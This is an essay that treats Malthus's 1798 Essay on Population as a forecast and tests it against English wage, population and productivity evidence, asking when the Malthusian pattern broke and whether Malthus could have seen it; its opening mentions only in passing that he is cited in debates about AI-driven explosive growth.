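# Malthus's 1798 Essay on Population as a failed forecast, and its use in arguments about AI

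## What did Malthus claim in 1798, and was it a forecast?

Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834) was an English clergyman and later a professor of political economy. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that the poor could never make large and lasting gains, because any gain would lead them to have more children, and the extra people would use it up. Economists call an economy a Malthusian trap if better technology leads in the long run to more people rather than higher living standards. They commonly say that Malthus described the past well but was wrong about the future, since Britain was leaving the trap as he wrote.

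A few terms recur in discussions of Malthus's record. Income per head is a country's total output divided by its population, adjusted for prices, and the real wage is what a worker's pay can buy. A growth regime is a long period in which output, population and income per head have a stable relationship. The demographic transition is the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones, with fast population growth in between. Malthus is also cited in arguments about whether artificial intelligence could bring explosive growth, meaning that world output would grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. People use him there as an example of someone who trusted an old pattern just as it stopped holding. Whether the example fits depends first on what he predicted.

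### The optimists he answered

Malthus was thirty-two and unknown when he published the *Essay* anonymously. In the preface, he said it grew out of a conversation with a friend about an essay by the English political philosopher William Godwin. Malthus's other main target was the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who wrote his sketch of human progress while outlawed by the revolutionary government and died before it was published.

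As Malthus reports him, Godwin blamed almost all vice and misery on human institutions, above all property. Without them, people would share what they had, benevolence would replace self-love, and half an hour's work a day from each man would be enough. Godwin also conjectured that sexual desire might die out and that human life might lengthen without any fixed limit. Condorcet too expected lifespans to grow indefinitely, and he proposed insurance funds for the old, widows and orphans.

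Godwin and Condorcet had both noticed the objection about population growth. Godwin replied that three quarters of the habitable globe was uncultivated and that "myriads of centuries" of growth might pass before the earth was full. Condorcet described a future in which population outgrew the food supply and mankind swung between good times and bad, but he thought that future was very distant.

### The argument

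Malthus began from two postulates: people need food, and the passion between the sexes "will remain nearly in its present state". The second is already a prediction. He defended it by saying that desire seemed as strong in his day as it had been two or four thousand years earlier.

Malthus claimed that unchecked population grows geometrically, doubling every twenty-five years, while food production grows at best arithmetically, by the same fixed amount every twenty-five years. He applied these ratios to Britain, starting with seven million people and just enough food for them.

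| Years from the start | People, if nothing checks them (millions) | People the food can support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

In Malthus's series for the whole world, population grows as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and food as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, with each step taking 25 years. After *n* steps, population is 2ⁿ and food is *n* + 1, so after 225 years they are 512 and 10.

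Malthus had much better evidence for his population series than for his food series. In the northern American states, where land was plentiful, population had doubled in about twenty-five years, and in the back settlements it had doubled in fifteen. He had no such record for food. He offered the arithmetical ratio as a generous upper limit, reasoning that once farmers had taken up all the fertile land, they could only improve what they already had. But his argument does not depend on that exact ratio. A population that doubles every twenty-five years grows by about 2.8% a year, and he needs only the claim that food cannot grow that fast forever.

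Malthus also did not offer the table as a forecast. He wrote that the surplus millions "could never have existed", since people cannot live without food. Something must always hold population down to the food supply, and the *Essay* is mainly about what does this.

Malthus named two checks on population. The preventive check lowers births, chiefly because people marry later when they foresee that they could not support a family. His examples range from the educated man on a small income who would drop two or three ranks by marrying, to the farmer's son waiting for a farm, to the labourer who hesitates to divide eighteen pence a day among four or five people. The positive check raises deaths, mostly among the poor, through hunger, bad housing, hard labour and disease. Malthus thought he could see it in the countryside, where labourers' sons who looked fourteen or fifteen were often eighteen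 or nineteen. He concluded that both checks amount to misery or vice. He counted even a slight delay of marriage as a form of misery, and believed that delay usually drove men to vice.

The checks and the labour market together produce a cycle. Suppose a country has just enough food for its people to live easily.

1. Numbers rise before food does, say from seven million to seven and a half or eight.
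2. The same food now goes round more people. More labourers compete for work, so wages fall while food prices rise.
3. Marriage and child-rearing become so hard that population stops growing.
4. Cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more hands, break new ground and manure the old, until food has caught up.
5. Labourers are comfortable again, they marry earlier, and the cycle starts over.

Economists have since turned this into a formal model. Malthus admitted that the swings were irregular and hard to see. He complained that historians wrote about the upper classes, and he noted that money wages often stayed level while food prices gradually rose, which hid the fall in the real wage.

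Malthus stressed two consequences. The first was that giving the poor money would not help them as a class. If the rich topped up every labourer's pay from eighteen pence to five shillings, the country would have no more meat, and buyers would bid up its price. The second was that growth in manufacturing would not help them much either. If a country accumulated capital and employed more people in workshops without increasing its food supply, higher food prices would soon cancel the rise in wages. He accepted that a small trading country such as Holland could import the food it needed, but doubted that a large one could.

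### His rule for judging predictions

Before making his main argument, Malthus explained what entitles someone to make a prediction. We infer the future from regularities we have observed, so anyone who predicts a departure from them must show signs that it is already under way. His example is a writer who claims that man will ultimately become an ostrich. Malthus says he cannot properly contradict this, but the writer ought first to show that human necks have been getting longer, that lips are hardening, and that hair is beginning to turn into "stubs of feathers". Until then, he says, it is a waste of eloquence to describe how happy people will be as ostriches.

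Godwin's conjecture about desire clearly fails this test. Some people have always been indifferent to sex, but Malthus saw no evidence that their number was growing.

Lifespan is a harder case, because Condorcet could point to real improvements in medicine, diet and housing. Malthus answered with a distinction between a limit nobody can locate and no limit at all. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and small legs, and they kept getting them. Nobody could name the size at which this would stop. Yet Malthus was sure that the head and legs would never be as small as a rat's. In the same way a gardener may grow a larger carnation than anyone has seen, but not one the size of a large cabbage. A visible trend is a reason to expect somewhat more of the same, and no reason to extend it for ever. (He doubted that the natural span of human life showed any trend in the first place.)

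Malthus accepted that history is full of discoveries nobody foresaw, and he even expected great discoveries in every science, "particularly in physics". But he wrote that a person who had predicted the earlier ones without any indication from past facts would "deserve the name of seer or prophet, but not of philosopher". He added that we also learn from experience where progress stops. The first people to improve telescopes might have thought that longer tubes and bigger mirrors would always show more, until they ran into narrow fields of view, dim images and the disturbance of the air. The example turned out to be a poor one, because astronomers have since built much larger telescopes.

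The rule is a good standard of evidence. The fact that surprises happen is not an argument for any particular surprise, and Godwin had little else to offer for immortality. But Malthus took too much from the rule, because a novelty that nobody is yet entitled to predict may still occur. He had just conceded that unforeseen discoveries are common, which was some reason to hold his own long-range conclusions loosely, but he did not do so.

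He also left one of Condorcet's proposals untested. Condorcet had suggested that a future society, free of superstition, could limit births by means that Malthus would describe only as promiscuity or "something else as unnatural", most likely contraception. This required no change in human desire. Malthus objected that it would destroy the virtue and purity of manners that the optimists themselves wanted, but he did not argue that it would fail or ask whether there were signs of it.

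### What he forecast

In the popular account, Malthus predicted a famine, or a time when mankind would exhaust the earth. The textbook *Sources for Western Society* titles its extract from the *Essay* "Predicting a Population Catastrophe". Elfstrom (2018), in an essay for *The Montréal Review*, writes that Malthus thought in 1798 that mankind had already exceeded the earth's capacity, and notes that the population has since grown from about one billion to more than seven.

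The passage behind this reputation is in Malthus's seventh chapter, where he wrote that "gigantic inevitable famine stalks in the rear" and cuts the population to what the world's food can support. But famine comes last in that passage, and only if vice, war, epidemics and plague have not reduced the population enough. On the same page he remarked that some European states had perhaps never known an absolute famine. He claimed to know that something would hold numbers down, writing that one could "with certainty predict the fact" even if one could not always "predict the mode".

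Malthus argued that population was already pressing on the food supply, though the popular version credits him with the view he was attacking, that the problem lay in the future. Robert Wallace, an earlier Scottish writer on population, expected no difficulty until the whole earth was cultivated like a garden, and Godwin and Condorcet also put it far off. Malthus answered that a danger so remote "might fairly be left to providence", but that the real difficulty was "not thirty years, or even thirty days" away and had pressed on mankind through all recorded history. Elfstrom is therefore half right. Malthus did write that numbers had long since passed the means of subsistence, but he meant the food that people were then producing. He set no ceiling for the planet, and wrote of his calculation, "No limits whatever are placed to the productions of the earth".

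The strongest argument that Malthus has been misread is that his geometrical ratio describes population without checks. Rose stresses this in *What Malthus Missed, and Attacks on Individualists*, along with Malthus's view that people took their means into account when they had children. Rose imagines a family of four living on 400 bushels of food a year, which then gets 500. The parents can have a third child and keep everyone at 100 bushels, or stay at four and have 125 each. Malthus expected most poor families to have the child, but on Rose's reading he hoped that instruction could lead them to choose the larger shares. Elfstrom reports that the historian Robert Mayhew, who is sympathetic to Malthus, complains that people on both sides of the debate show little sign of having read him or noticed how his thinking developed.

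The text supports these defenders on resource exhaustion. But that does not mean Malthus made no forecast in 1798, and Rose's hopeful quotations come from later editions. In the first edition, Malthus wrote that the pressure of population on food "will for ever continue to exist" unless our physical nature changes. In chapter 14 he went further, claiming that in a long-settled country, no sacrifice or exertion by the rich could make the lower classes as well off as common people had been in the northern American states about thirty years earlier. He did not expect experience to contradict this even if he lived a thousand years, as long as the laws of nature stayed the same.

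In the sentence just before this one, Malthus called his argument conclusive against "any great and decided amelioration of the condition of the lower classes". His claim therefore covers more than what the rich might do for the poor, so a defender cannot exclude later gains because they came by other means. He did allow that the poor might get better schooling and fairer laws, and possibly more leisure. But he thought they could not all have enough to marry early and be confident of providing with ease for a large family.

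So Malthus did make a bold forecast. He specified whom it covered (the labouring poor of old countries), a standard of comparison, a horizon of a thousand years and a condition. A large and lasting rise in the real wage would refute it, but abundant food in a later century would not if the poor were still as badly off as before.

### The 1803 edition

Five years later Malthus published a second edition, about four times as long and this time under his own name. In the new preface, reprinted in *Parallel Chapters from the First and Second Editions* (1894), he said he had changed his mind on a point of principle. He now thought there could be a check on population that was neither vice nor misery. He called it moral restraint, which meant putting off marriage until one could support children and remaining strictly chaste in the meantime.

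The addition left most of the argument unchanged. Malthus kept the ratios (with Britain now starting from eleven million people), the cycle of wages, and the claim that the constant pressure of population growth tends to prevent any great permanent improvement among the poor. But the addition removed the premise on which the 1798 conclusion had rested, that every check is itself an evil. Without that premise, poverty depends on what people do and is no longer a necessity. Malthus saw this, and wrote that he had tried "to soften some of the harshest conclusions of the first essay". He said that only readers who thought any check worse than the evils it relieved would still have to regard the poverty of the lower classes as "absolutely irremediable".

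In a later edition, which Rose quotes, Malthus imagined that in some centuries Britain could have two or three times its population, with every man much better fed and clothed. But this depended on conditions he was not confident people would meet. When critics accused him of giving moral restraint too little weight in his survey of actual societies, he added a note saying that he "should be very glad to believe" himself mistaken, but feared he had not erred much in the strict sense he had given the term.

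## How well did he describe the economy before 1798?

The usual view is that Malthus was right about the past, and Max Roser defends it with English data in *Breaking out of the Malthusian trap* (Our World in Data, 2020). Testing this view requires a version of Malthus's argument with numerical predictions.

### The modern model

Economists usually write income per head as

y = A(T/N)^b

where A is the level of technology, T is the amount of land, N is the population and b is land's share of output. The larger b is, the more crowding hurts. If b is 1/3, doubling the population on the same land cuts income per head by about a fifth. Since the amount of land stays the same, it follows that

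growth of income per head = growth of technology − b × growth of population.

The model's other assumption is that population grows when income per head is above some fixed level and shrinks when it is below.

Economists call this level the subsistence income, a misleading name because it can be far above what people need to stay alive. Gregory Clark, the best-known modern defender of the model, defines it in *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, a chapter of his book *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), as the income at which births equal deaths. It depends on marriage customs and disease. An English farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650. Clark counts both as subsistence wages because the population was stable at both dates, though two pounds a day would have kept a labourer fit for work. Oddly, the model implies that war and bad sanitation make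 the survivors better off and that better hygiene makes people poorer.

In this model a single invention, such as a better plough, raises income only until the population catches up. If technology keeps improving, income per head stops rising once b times population growth equals the growth of technology. Brad DeLong, in *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, guesses that world population rose from 15 million in 3000 BCE to 500 million in 1500, or about 0.08% a year. If b is 1/3, an illustrative value, that growth cancels technological progress of about 0.03% a year. Technology would then have improved about threefold over those 4,500 years without raising income per head.

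DeLong also uses the 0.08% growth rate as evidence of poverty. He estimates that a well-fed pre-industrial population grows by about 1.4% a year, so people who multiplied so slowly must have been badly nourished. This fits the evidence from skeletons, which indicates that poor diets made people about four inches shorter.

However, the model allows some economies to stay richer than others. A population keeps growing only while income stays somewhat above the subsistence level, so an economy with steady technological progress settles at a higher income than one with none. The economic historian Karl Gunnar Persson built a model of this kind with Peter Skott in the 1980s. *The Malthus delusion* (Persson 2008) treats the classic trap as the special case in which progress does not last. The model excludes income that keeps rising for centuries while technology improves at a slow, constant rate.

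### England after the Black Death

The plague that reached England in June 1348 is the closest thing to an experiment on the model, because it killed people but left the land intact. Roser takes his figures from the reconstruction of British output since 1270 by Stephen Broadberry and co-authors. The population fell from 4.8 million to 2.6 million in three years, so the survivors could abandon the worst land and farm the best. Average income rose from about £800 a year in modern prices to more than £1,000 within five years and close to £1,200 by the end of the century.

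If b is 1/3, a fall in population of that size should raise income by about 23%, close to the first jump. The rest of the rise requires a larger b or some other cause. One possible cause is the continued fall in population until 1450, which the St. Louis Fed's *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England* (2023) notes.

The model also seems to fit the period from 1450 to 1650, when English output more than doubled but the population grew just as fast, so income per head stayed flat. Roser presents this as the other side of the Malthusian trap, in which population growth keeps higher output from raising incomes.

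But this reading doesn't fit incomes around 1600, when England's population was back to its pre-plague level. With the same land and technology, income per person should have fallen back to about £800, but on Broadberry's figures it was still near £1,200. Each person was producing about 50% more than before 1348, and population growth had not taken the gain away. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, interpret the same estimates as slow but steady growth from 1270 onward.

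Clark's wage series fits the model much better. In his data, the real wage of unskilled building workers rose strongly between 1300 and 1450, then fell until 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues plot these wages against population and find that England had almost exactly the same population and real wage in 1630 as in 1300. If technology had improved much in between, the same number of people would have earned more.

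Historians have not settled which wage series to believe, and the choice matters a good deal here. Guthmann, in *The Malthusian Trap Never Existed*, doubts that Clark's sample represents the working population, or that medieval wages measured what workers produced. Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, also asks whether it is anachronistic to assume competitive labour markets. Persson adds that wages depend on bargaining power, which the plague improved for farm workers and later population growth eroded. Bouscasse and colleagues answer that their results would be unaffected if employers always underpaid by the same proportion, and only slightly biased if that proportion changed slowly.

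Part of the disagreement may come from working time. Some historians estimate that people worked far fewer days a year after the plague and returned to the old number by the early seventeenth century, although others find only modest changes. Longer working years would help explain how income per head held steady after 1450 while daily wages fell. They would not explain why income per head was higher in 1600 than before the plague, since by those estimates people worked about the same number of days at both times.

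### A test across countries

*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested the model beyond England, which has unusually good records. It used data from many countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If the model is right, places with better technology should have had more people per square kilometre without being richer.

They needed a measure of technology that population had not caused, since large populations may invent more. They used the number of years since a country's inhabitants had taken up farming, reasoning that an early start led to earlier writing, metalworking and cities. They then compared countries, allowing for soil quality, latitude, access to water and continent.

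In the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per head, and the income effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Land that was 1% more productive raised density by 0.58% and income by 0.04%. The results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar.

The evidence on population density is strong. In a sample of 96 countries, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication to isolate the part of the variation in when farming began that came from natural luck, and the effect on density grew to 2.08%. The evidence on living standards is weaker because they had too few income figures to do the same. Their income estimate, based on 31 countries, is also compatible with an effect of about 0.4%. That is much smaller than the effect on density,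 but it would mean that technology made people somewhat richer.

The income figures, which come from the economist Angus Maddison, are also disputed. Clark dismisses Maddison's early estimates as guesses that assume better technology must have brought higher living standards. Ashraf and Galor worried about the opposite bias, that Maddison might have filled gaps by assuming stagnation. Maddison denied this, and Ashraf and Galor reran their test with different weights. Giving populous countries more weight raised the estimated effect on income in 1500 to 0.28%, still not distinguishable from zero.

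### Did births and deaths follow wages?

The trap requires that more people lower income and that higher income produce more people. There is good evidence for the first effect besides the Black Death. In *The Race Between Population and Technology*, Crafts and Mills estimate that before 1760 English wages could hold steady only if population grew by no more than about 0.4% a year. In eighteenth-century Germany, real wages fell sharply as population grew, according to *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*.

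The second link is harder to establish because wages affect births and deaths, which in turn affect wages. Nicolini (2006), in *Was Malthus Right?*, tried to separate these effects in English records from 1541 to 1840. He used a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each series depends on the past values of all the others. To identify causes, he relied partly on the length of pregnancy, which delays any response of births to wages by at least nine months. He then traced what followed a typical-sized, unexpected rise in the real wage.

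| Period | Change in deaths over the next ten years | Change in births over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1541–1640 | down about 17% | up 5% |
| 1641–1740 | up 2% | up 11% |
| 1741–1840 | down 2% | down 9% |

In the first century, both of Malthus's checks worked as he described. After 1640 the positive check had practically disappeared, and after 1740 higher wages led to fewer births. Nicolini concludes that "the world before Malthus was not so Malthusian". But his method detects responses within about ten years, so it could miss a slow response that builds up over generations. Other English evidence supports the preventive check. *Malthus in the Bedroom* reports that couples had their children closer together when real wages were high.

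Bouscasse and colleagues looked directly for the slow response of population to income in data from 1250 to 1870, and found a weak one. By their estimates, a doubling of real income added only about 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. From this they calculate that population and wages would take 116 years to get halfway back to normal after a plague if the number of days worked varied, as some historians think, and 354 years if it did not. They cite two earlier studies with estimates of 107 and 431 years.

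After the Black Death, the English population fell to a low point in 1450 and took about 150 years to return to its old level. At the speeds Bouscasse and colleagues estimate, the response to high wages would have closed only between a quarter and three-fifths of the gap in that time. Something else must have closed the rest, and the retreat of the plague is an obvious candidate. Persson quotes a similar conclusion from Ronald Lee and Michael Anderson, who found that most long-term changes in English fertility and mortality had causes unrelated to wages, such as weather, disease or changes in institutions.

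### A long run of centuries

If population takes centuries to respond, the response may have mattered little to the people living through it. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* that the Malthusian long run "is so long that it almost doesn't matter". New farming methods, trade or investment in mills and draft animals could create what he calls headroom, and a plague, an invasion or another improvement usually arrived before population growth had used it up. He is answering readers of his blog, who often tell him that a well-run society such as the Roman Empire cannot have made ordinary people better off because population growth would have cancelled the gain.

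Devereaux also points out that world population never stopped growing after farming began, so mankind never reached the ceiling. This is a good objection to a version of Malthus with a fixed ceiling, but not to the modern model, in which population keeps growing as long as technology improves. His point about timing is stronger, and the estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues support it. He accepts that what he calls "Malthusian interactions" occurred: crowding held wages down before the Black Death, and scarce labour often raised them afterwards.

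He has another argument, about what income measures. Two societies may both supply 3,000 calories a day, while one has tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, and the other has thatched huts and no pottery. Population growth need not remove such comforts, since they do little to change births and deaths. DeLong, who defends the model, concedes much of this. He is very confident that there was stagnation in the necessities that affect survival and reproduction, but he declines to put a number on luxuries or culture.

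Guthmann goes further and denies that the trap existed. He measures prosperity by the share of Europeans living in towns of more than 5,000 people, because a society can support many townspeople only if its farmers produce a surplus. Europe had over 400 such towns at the height of the Roman Empire, 30 to 40 in the seventh century, and about 400 again on the eve of the Black Death. The urban share did not pass its Roman peak until the nineteenth century. Guthmann sees long periods of growth and decline in this record, and no sign of income returning to a fixed level.

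The urban share of the population is an imperfect measure of income, and Ashraf and Galor reject it as a substitute. They argue that better technology makes a country denser and therefore more urban, even if nobody eats better. Persson replies, in effect, that farm workers still have to feed the townspeople. In his example, if the urban share rises from 5% to 20% and the gap between urban and rural incomes widens, each farm worker must produce more than three times as much. He also cites estimates that Roman income per head was at least twice a bare minimum. Those estimates alone don't contradict Clark, whose subsistence income can be well above that minimum. The fall in income after Rome's collapse is harder to reconcile with the view that income hardly moved.

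DeLong replies to Guthmann that a Malthusian economy would produce such waves anyway. In *Hoisted from the Archives* (2023), he simulates one in which technology improves by 5% a century, population grows by 1% a year when income is 40% above subsistence, and random shocks represent plagues and good harvests. In one run, income per head rises for 500 years, crashes, and then changes little for 400 years. He argues that long rises and falls do not refute the model, though he does not think Greece and Rome owed their prosperity to luck alone.

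He is right about that, but if the model fits centuries of rising income as well as it fits centuries of stagnation, the income record before 1500 can hardly count strongly in its favour. The case for the model then depends more on direct tests of whether population responded to income, and the model does worst on those tests.

### How far "right up to 1798" is true

The common verdict on Malthus is most accurate for food over very long periods. From the Bronze Age to about 1500, there is no good evidence of a lasting improvement in ordinary people's diets, and much technological progress went into supporting more people. He was also right that crowding lowered wages.

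He was less accurate about how quickly the gains disappeared. After the Black Death, English labourers had unusually high wages for several generations, much longer than his cycle of wages and marriages suggests. These gains followed the deaths of about half the population, so they don't contradict his view that only misery or vice could relieve the pressure. But the return to low wages could take more than a lifetime, and in the meantime a society could be much better off than its neighbours or its ancestors.

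In England, Malthus's model began to fail well before 1798. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1590, then grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800. Robinson, summarising their main chart, says that after about 1600 wages and population both grew and the simple model "falls apart". Wages then stagnated in the eighteenth century while the population rose quickly, so the pressure Malthus described had not gone away. But England had a much larger population in 1798 than in 1300, and its labourers were not correspondingly poorer.

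## When and why did the pattern break, and could he have known?

Proposed dates for the end of the old growth regime differ by up to 270 years because they are based on different measures. The usual story puts the break close to 1798. Max Roser writes in Our World in Data that Malthus worked out how the old economy functioned just as England was escaping from it. (His article misprints the year of the *Essay* as 1789.) Batson (2021), in *Misunderstanding Malthus’ mistake*, thinks that Malthus stopped being right not long after he published. But some kinds of growth had begun in England long before 1798, and growth reached most of the world much later.

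| Proposed date | Where | What began |
|---|---|---|
| About 1600 | England | Productivity growth of about 2% a decade |
| About 1685 | England | Population and income per head rising together |
| 1760s to 1800s | England | Factories, and a fall in the importance of land |
| 1800s to 1830s | England | A lasting rise in real wages |
| About 1870 | The world | Technology improving by about 2% a year |

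### Which date matters?

Bouscasse and colleagues give the earliest date for the start of growth, 1600, but only as the most likely one. They measure productivity, meaning how much England could produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Their simplest model gives a 60% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680.

Roser's date of 1685 is based on income per head, and it doesn't fit his own remark about timing. If England left the trap in 1685, Malthus was describing an economy that had ended 113 years earlier. But Malthus's forecast was about labourers, and income per head includes what landlords and merchants earn. It also rises when people work more days. In Clark's series, builders' real wages recovered somewhat in the seventeenth century, slipped a little between 1730 and 1800, and rose sharply only after that. In series by Charles Feinstein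 and Robert Allen, the rise comes a few decades later.

The traditional date for the break is the factory era. The first cotton mill opened in 1771, but for at least a generation the new machines did not obviously raise wages. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists, who he thought kept the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues blame population growth, which took England from 6 million people in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If they are right, population growth was still holding down wages when Malthus wrote.

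DeLong (2023), in *The Hinge of Human History*, prefers 1870 because he considers the whole world. He cites estimates by Allen and co-authors that workers in Amsterdam, Milan and Beijing earned substantially less in 1870 than 150 years earlier, and that workers in London earned perhaps slightly more. Clark's estimates for England are more optimistic, with wages in the 1860s about 50% higher than in the previous century, but wages in China and India were still low by any standard. On DeLong's account, the steamship and the submarine telegraph then spread the new techniques around the world, and the industrial research laboratory made invention a routine business.

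Roser's remark therefore fits English wages well, and they are the closest match to what Malthus forecast. Wages began their lasting rise within a few decades of the *Essay*, possibly within a few years. The pattern broke about two centuries earlier than the remark implies for English productivity, and about seventy years later for the world as a whole.

### His British table and the censuses

As a cruder test, the table compares Malthus's figures for Britain with the census counts for Great Britain, in millions, treating 1801 as his starting year.

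| Census year | Malthus: people, if nothing checks them | Malthus: people the food can support | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 7 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 1851 | 28 | 21 | 20.8 |
| 1901 | 112 | 35 | 37.0 |

The missing 75 million people of 1901 do not refute him, since his column of people shows unchecked growth and is not a prediction.

The close match between the census and the number of people Malthus projected could be fed is mostly luck, because his starting population was a third too low. If we start from the eleven million he used in 1803, his projected food supply would support 33 million people after fifty years and 55 million after a hundred, and the actual population stayed well below both figures.

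His limit on food has also held up better than its reputation suggests. English farmers now grow about ten times as much on the same land as they did four centuries ago, according to Our World in Data's *Rising yields, falling hunger*. Malthus's arithmetical series would have allowed a tenfold increase between 1798 and 2023 alone, so English yields have not exceeded the limit he presented as generous. Food could still outpace population because population grew much more slowly than he thought it would if unchecked.

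The censuses show that the British population took about fifty years to double after 1801, twice as long as Malthus said an unchecked population would take. Something was checking its growth, as he said. But he expected the checks to leave labourers no better off, and by 1901 labourers were much better off. Britain was also importing most of its wheat by then, which he had doubted a large country could do.

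Malthus's later, more hopeful guess was also too low. He imagined Britain's population doubling or tripling over centuries, but it more than tripled within one. Econlib, an online library of economics, notes that his predictions for British population and production were less gloomy than people say but still fell far short of what happened.

### Technology outran population

Malthus's forecast would hold only if production could not stay ahead of a growing population for long, and if better-off people went on having more surviving children. Both premises eventually failed, but at different times.

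The modern model gives a threshold for the first failure, because people can multiply only so fast however well they eat. With DeLong's figure of 1.4% a year for a well-fed population, and with *b* (land's share of output) at 1/3, population growth can cancel at most

1/3 × 1.4% ≈ 0.47% a year

of technological progress. With slower progress than this, population growth can catch up, and income settles at some level. With faster progress it never catches up, and income per head keeps rising for as long as the progress lasts.

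The threshold depends heavily on both numbers. DeLong uses a *b* of 1/2, which raises the threshold to 0.7%. If population could double every twenty-five years, as Malthus reported for America, the threshold would be about 0.9% even with a *b* of 1/3.

For the world as a whole, this arithmetic supports DeLong's date. According to a review of his book, Strange Loop Canon's *Slouching Towards Utopia*, he estimates that technology was doubling every 500 years between 1500 and 1770, every 150 years between 1770 and 1870, and every 35 years after that. Those rates equal annual growth of 0.14%, 0.46%, and 2%. They should be compared with a threshold of 0.7% rather than 0.47%, because DeLong's technology estimates assume that *b* is 1/2. On his numbers, the world crossed the threshold only after 1870, when growth was well above it.

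England crossed the threshold earlier, partly because the threshold fell. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that *b* was 0.54 before 1760, which implies a threshold of about 0.76% a year. Productivity was growing by only about 0.2%. They estimate that by 1860 *b* had fallen to 0.29, which implies a threshold of about 0.41%, and productivity growth had reached about 0.5%. The 1860 gap is small compared with the uncertainty in their estimates, so they suggest a crossing in the nineteenth century but not an exact date.

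They infer the fall in *b* from rents. After 1760 England had far more workers and far more capital on the same land. If land had still been as much of a bottleneck, competition for it should have pushed rents up steeply, but they rose only modestly. Land became less of a bottleneck mainly because of coal. Working animals and people run on food, and firewood needs forests, so an economy that relies on them for energy needs more land to grow. A steam engine burning coal needs very little land. Between 1800 and 1850, coal use in England and Wales doubled about every twenty-five years, the same rate Malthus gave for unchecked population.

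*A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021) models a similar idea from the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, who argued that coal and imports from the New World relieved Britain's shortage of land. In this model the relief has to come suddenly. If it comes gradually, population grows along with it, and the economy can end up needing all its workers on farms to feed the extra people. The real relief was less sudden, because coal use had been growing since the sixteenth century. But that growth sped up, and by the nineteenth century coal use was growing much faster than the population.

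### Births stopped rising with income

In the late nineteenth century, the link between income and births reversed, and richer families began to have fewer children. Bouscasse and colleagues mention two possible reasons: parents may have chosen to have fewer children and spend more on each as education became more valuable, and women may have gained more say within marriage. Malthus's postulate that the passion between the sexes would persist remained true, but he was wrong to assume that it would go on producing children at the same rate, because birth control largely separated the two.

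People disagree about which failure mattered more. One view is that it was the fall in births. Couples can have six or eight children, and with modern medicine most would survive, so population could grow faster than the roughly 2% a year at which economies have typically grown. On this view, invention only raised the limit on population, as it had for thousands of years, and we are rich because people stopped having enough children to reach it.

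The opposite view is that faster invention was enough to break the pattern. Krugman (2009) says in *Economic World History in One Picture* that the old balance broke down only when very rapid technological change outstripped population pressure for a long time. Some people add that a larger population contains more potential inventors, so population growth may partly offset the pressure it creates.

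The argument for births compares the wrong two numbers because it leaves out what the extra people produce. Income per head falls only if *b* times population growth exceeds the growth of technology. If technology improves by 2% a year and *b* is 1/2, population would have to grow by 4% a year to keep income per head from rising. World population growth has never been much above 2%.

The order of events also supports technology as the explanation. English wages were already rising while the population was growing quickly and before births began to fall. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that if population had kept responding to income as it did in 1860, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually have raised real wages to nineteen times what they would have been without it. That is not far from the 24-fold rise in average income that Roser reports between the centuries after the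 Black Death and today. But the calculation assumes the weak response of population to income that they found in English data, and the rise would take centuries.

Lower births still made a large difference to how rich people became. With the same 2% and a *b* of 1/2, income per head grows by 1.5% a year if population grows by 1%, and by 0.5% if population grows by 3%. After a century, people in the first case have more than four times their original income, and people in the second have about 1.6 times. (This assumes that the larger population would not have invented more.)

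Births would also matter more if technology slowed down. If it improved by only 0.5% a year, population growth of 1% would be enough to stop incomes from rising. Faster technology explains how the escape began, but it may not last without low birth rates. Those rates may not stay low, because people who want large families leave more descendants, some of whom may want large families too. Scientific American's *Are Malthus's Predicted 1798 Food Shortages Coming True?* (2008) ends by saying that we still do not really know whether we have beaten Malthus. That doubt is fair for the distant future, but his claim about wages in old countries has already failed.

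### What could he have seen in 1798?

Most of the famous inventions of the Industrial Revolution already existed when Malthus wrote in 1798. Thomas Newcomen had built his steam engine in 1712, the spinning jenny dated from 1764, and cotton mills had been running since 1771. Coal supplied about four-fifths of the energy used in England and Wales in 1800, according to figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley cited by Bouscasse and colleagues.

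Malthus could not see any benefit to labourers. Real wages had been flat or falling since about 1730. Productivity growth of 2% a decade comes to only about an eighth over sixty years, and nobody was measuring it. By his own rule, anyone predicting a large and lasting rise in wages ought to have shown that it had begun, and in 1798 it had not.

He also lacked a reliable population count. Britain held its first census in 1801, and until then writers could not agree whether the population was growing. In the *Essay*, Malthus discussed the dispute between Richard Price, who thought the population had fallen since 1688, and John Howlett, who thought it had grown. He guessed that the truth lay between them, but thought Price was closer to proving his case. In fact, the population of England had grown by more than half.

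A census would probably have made Malthus more confident. He believed that wealth had grown much faster than population since 1688, so he had to explain why labourers had gained so little. He argued that manufacturing did not feed them. With the right figures, he could have given a simpler explanation from his own theory, that fast population growth had held wages down.

Wrigley argues that the classical economists, including Adam Smith and David Ricardo as well as Malthus, missed the change because they assumed an economy in which nearly everything came from the soil. Food, wool, leather and timber all came from the land, and so did the fuel for most kinds of work. Since land was limited, growth had to slow eventually, and given that assumption they reasoned well. They did not see that coal had begun to remove the limit. This is easier to understand given that in 1798 much of the coal heated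 houses, and early steam engines mostly pumped water out of mines.

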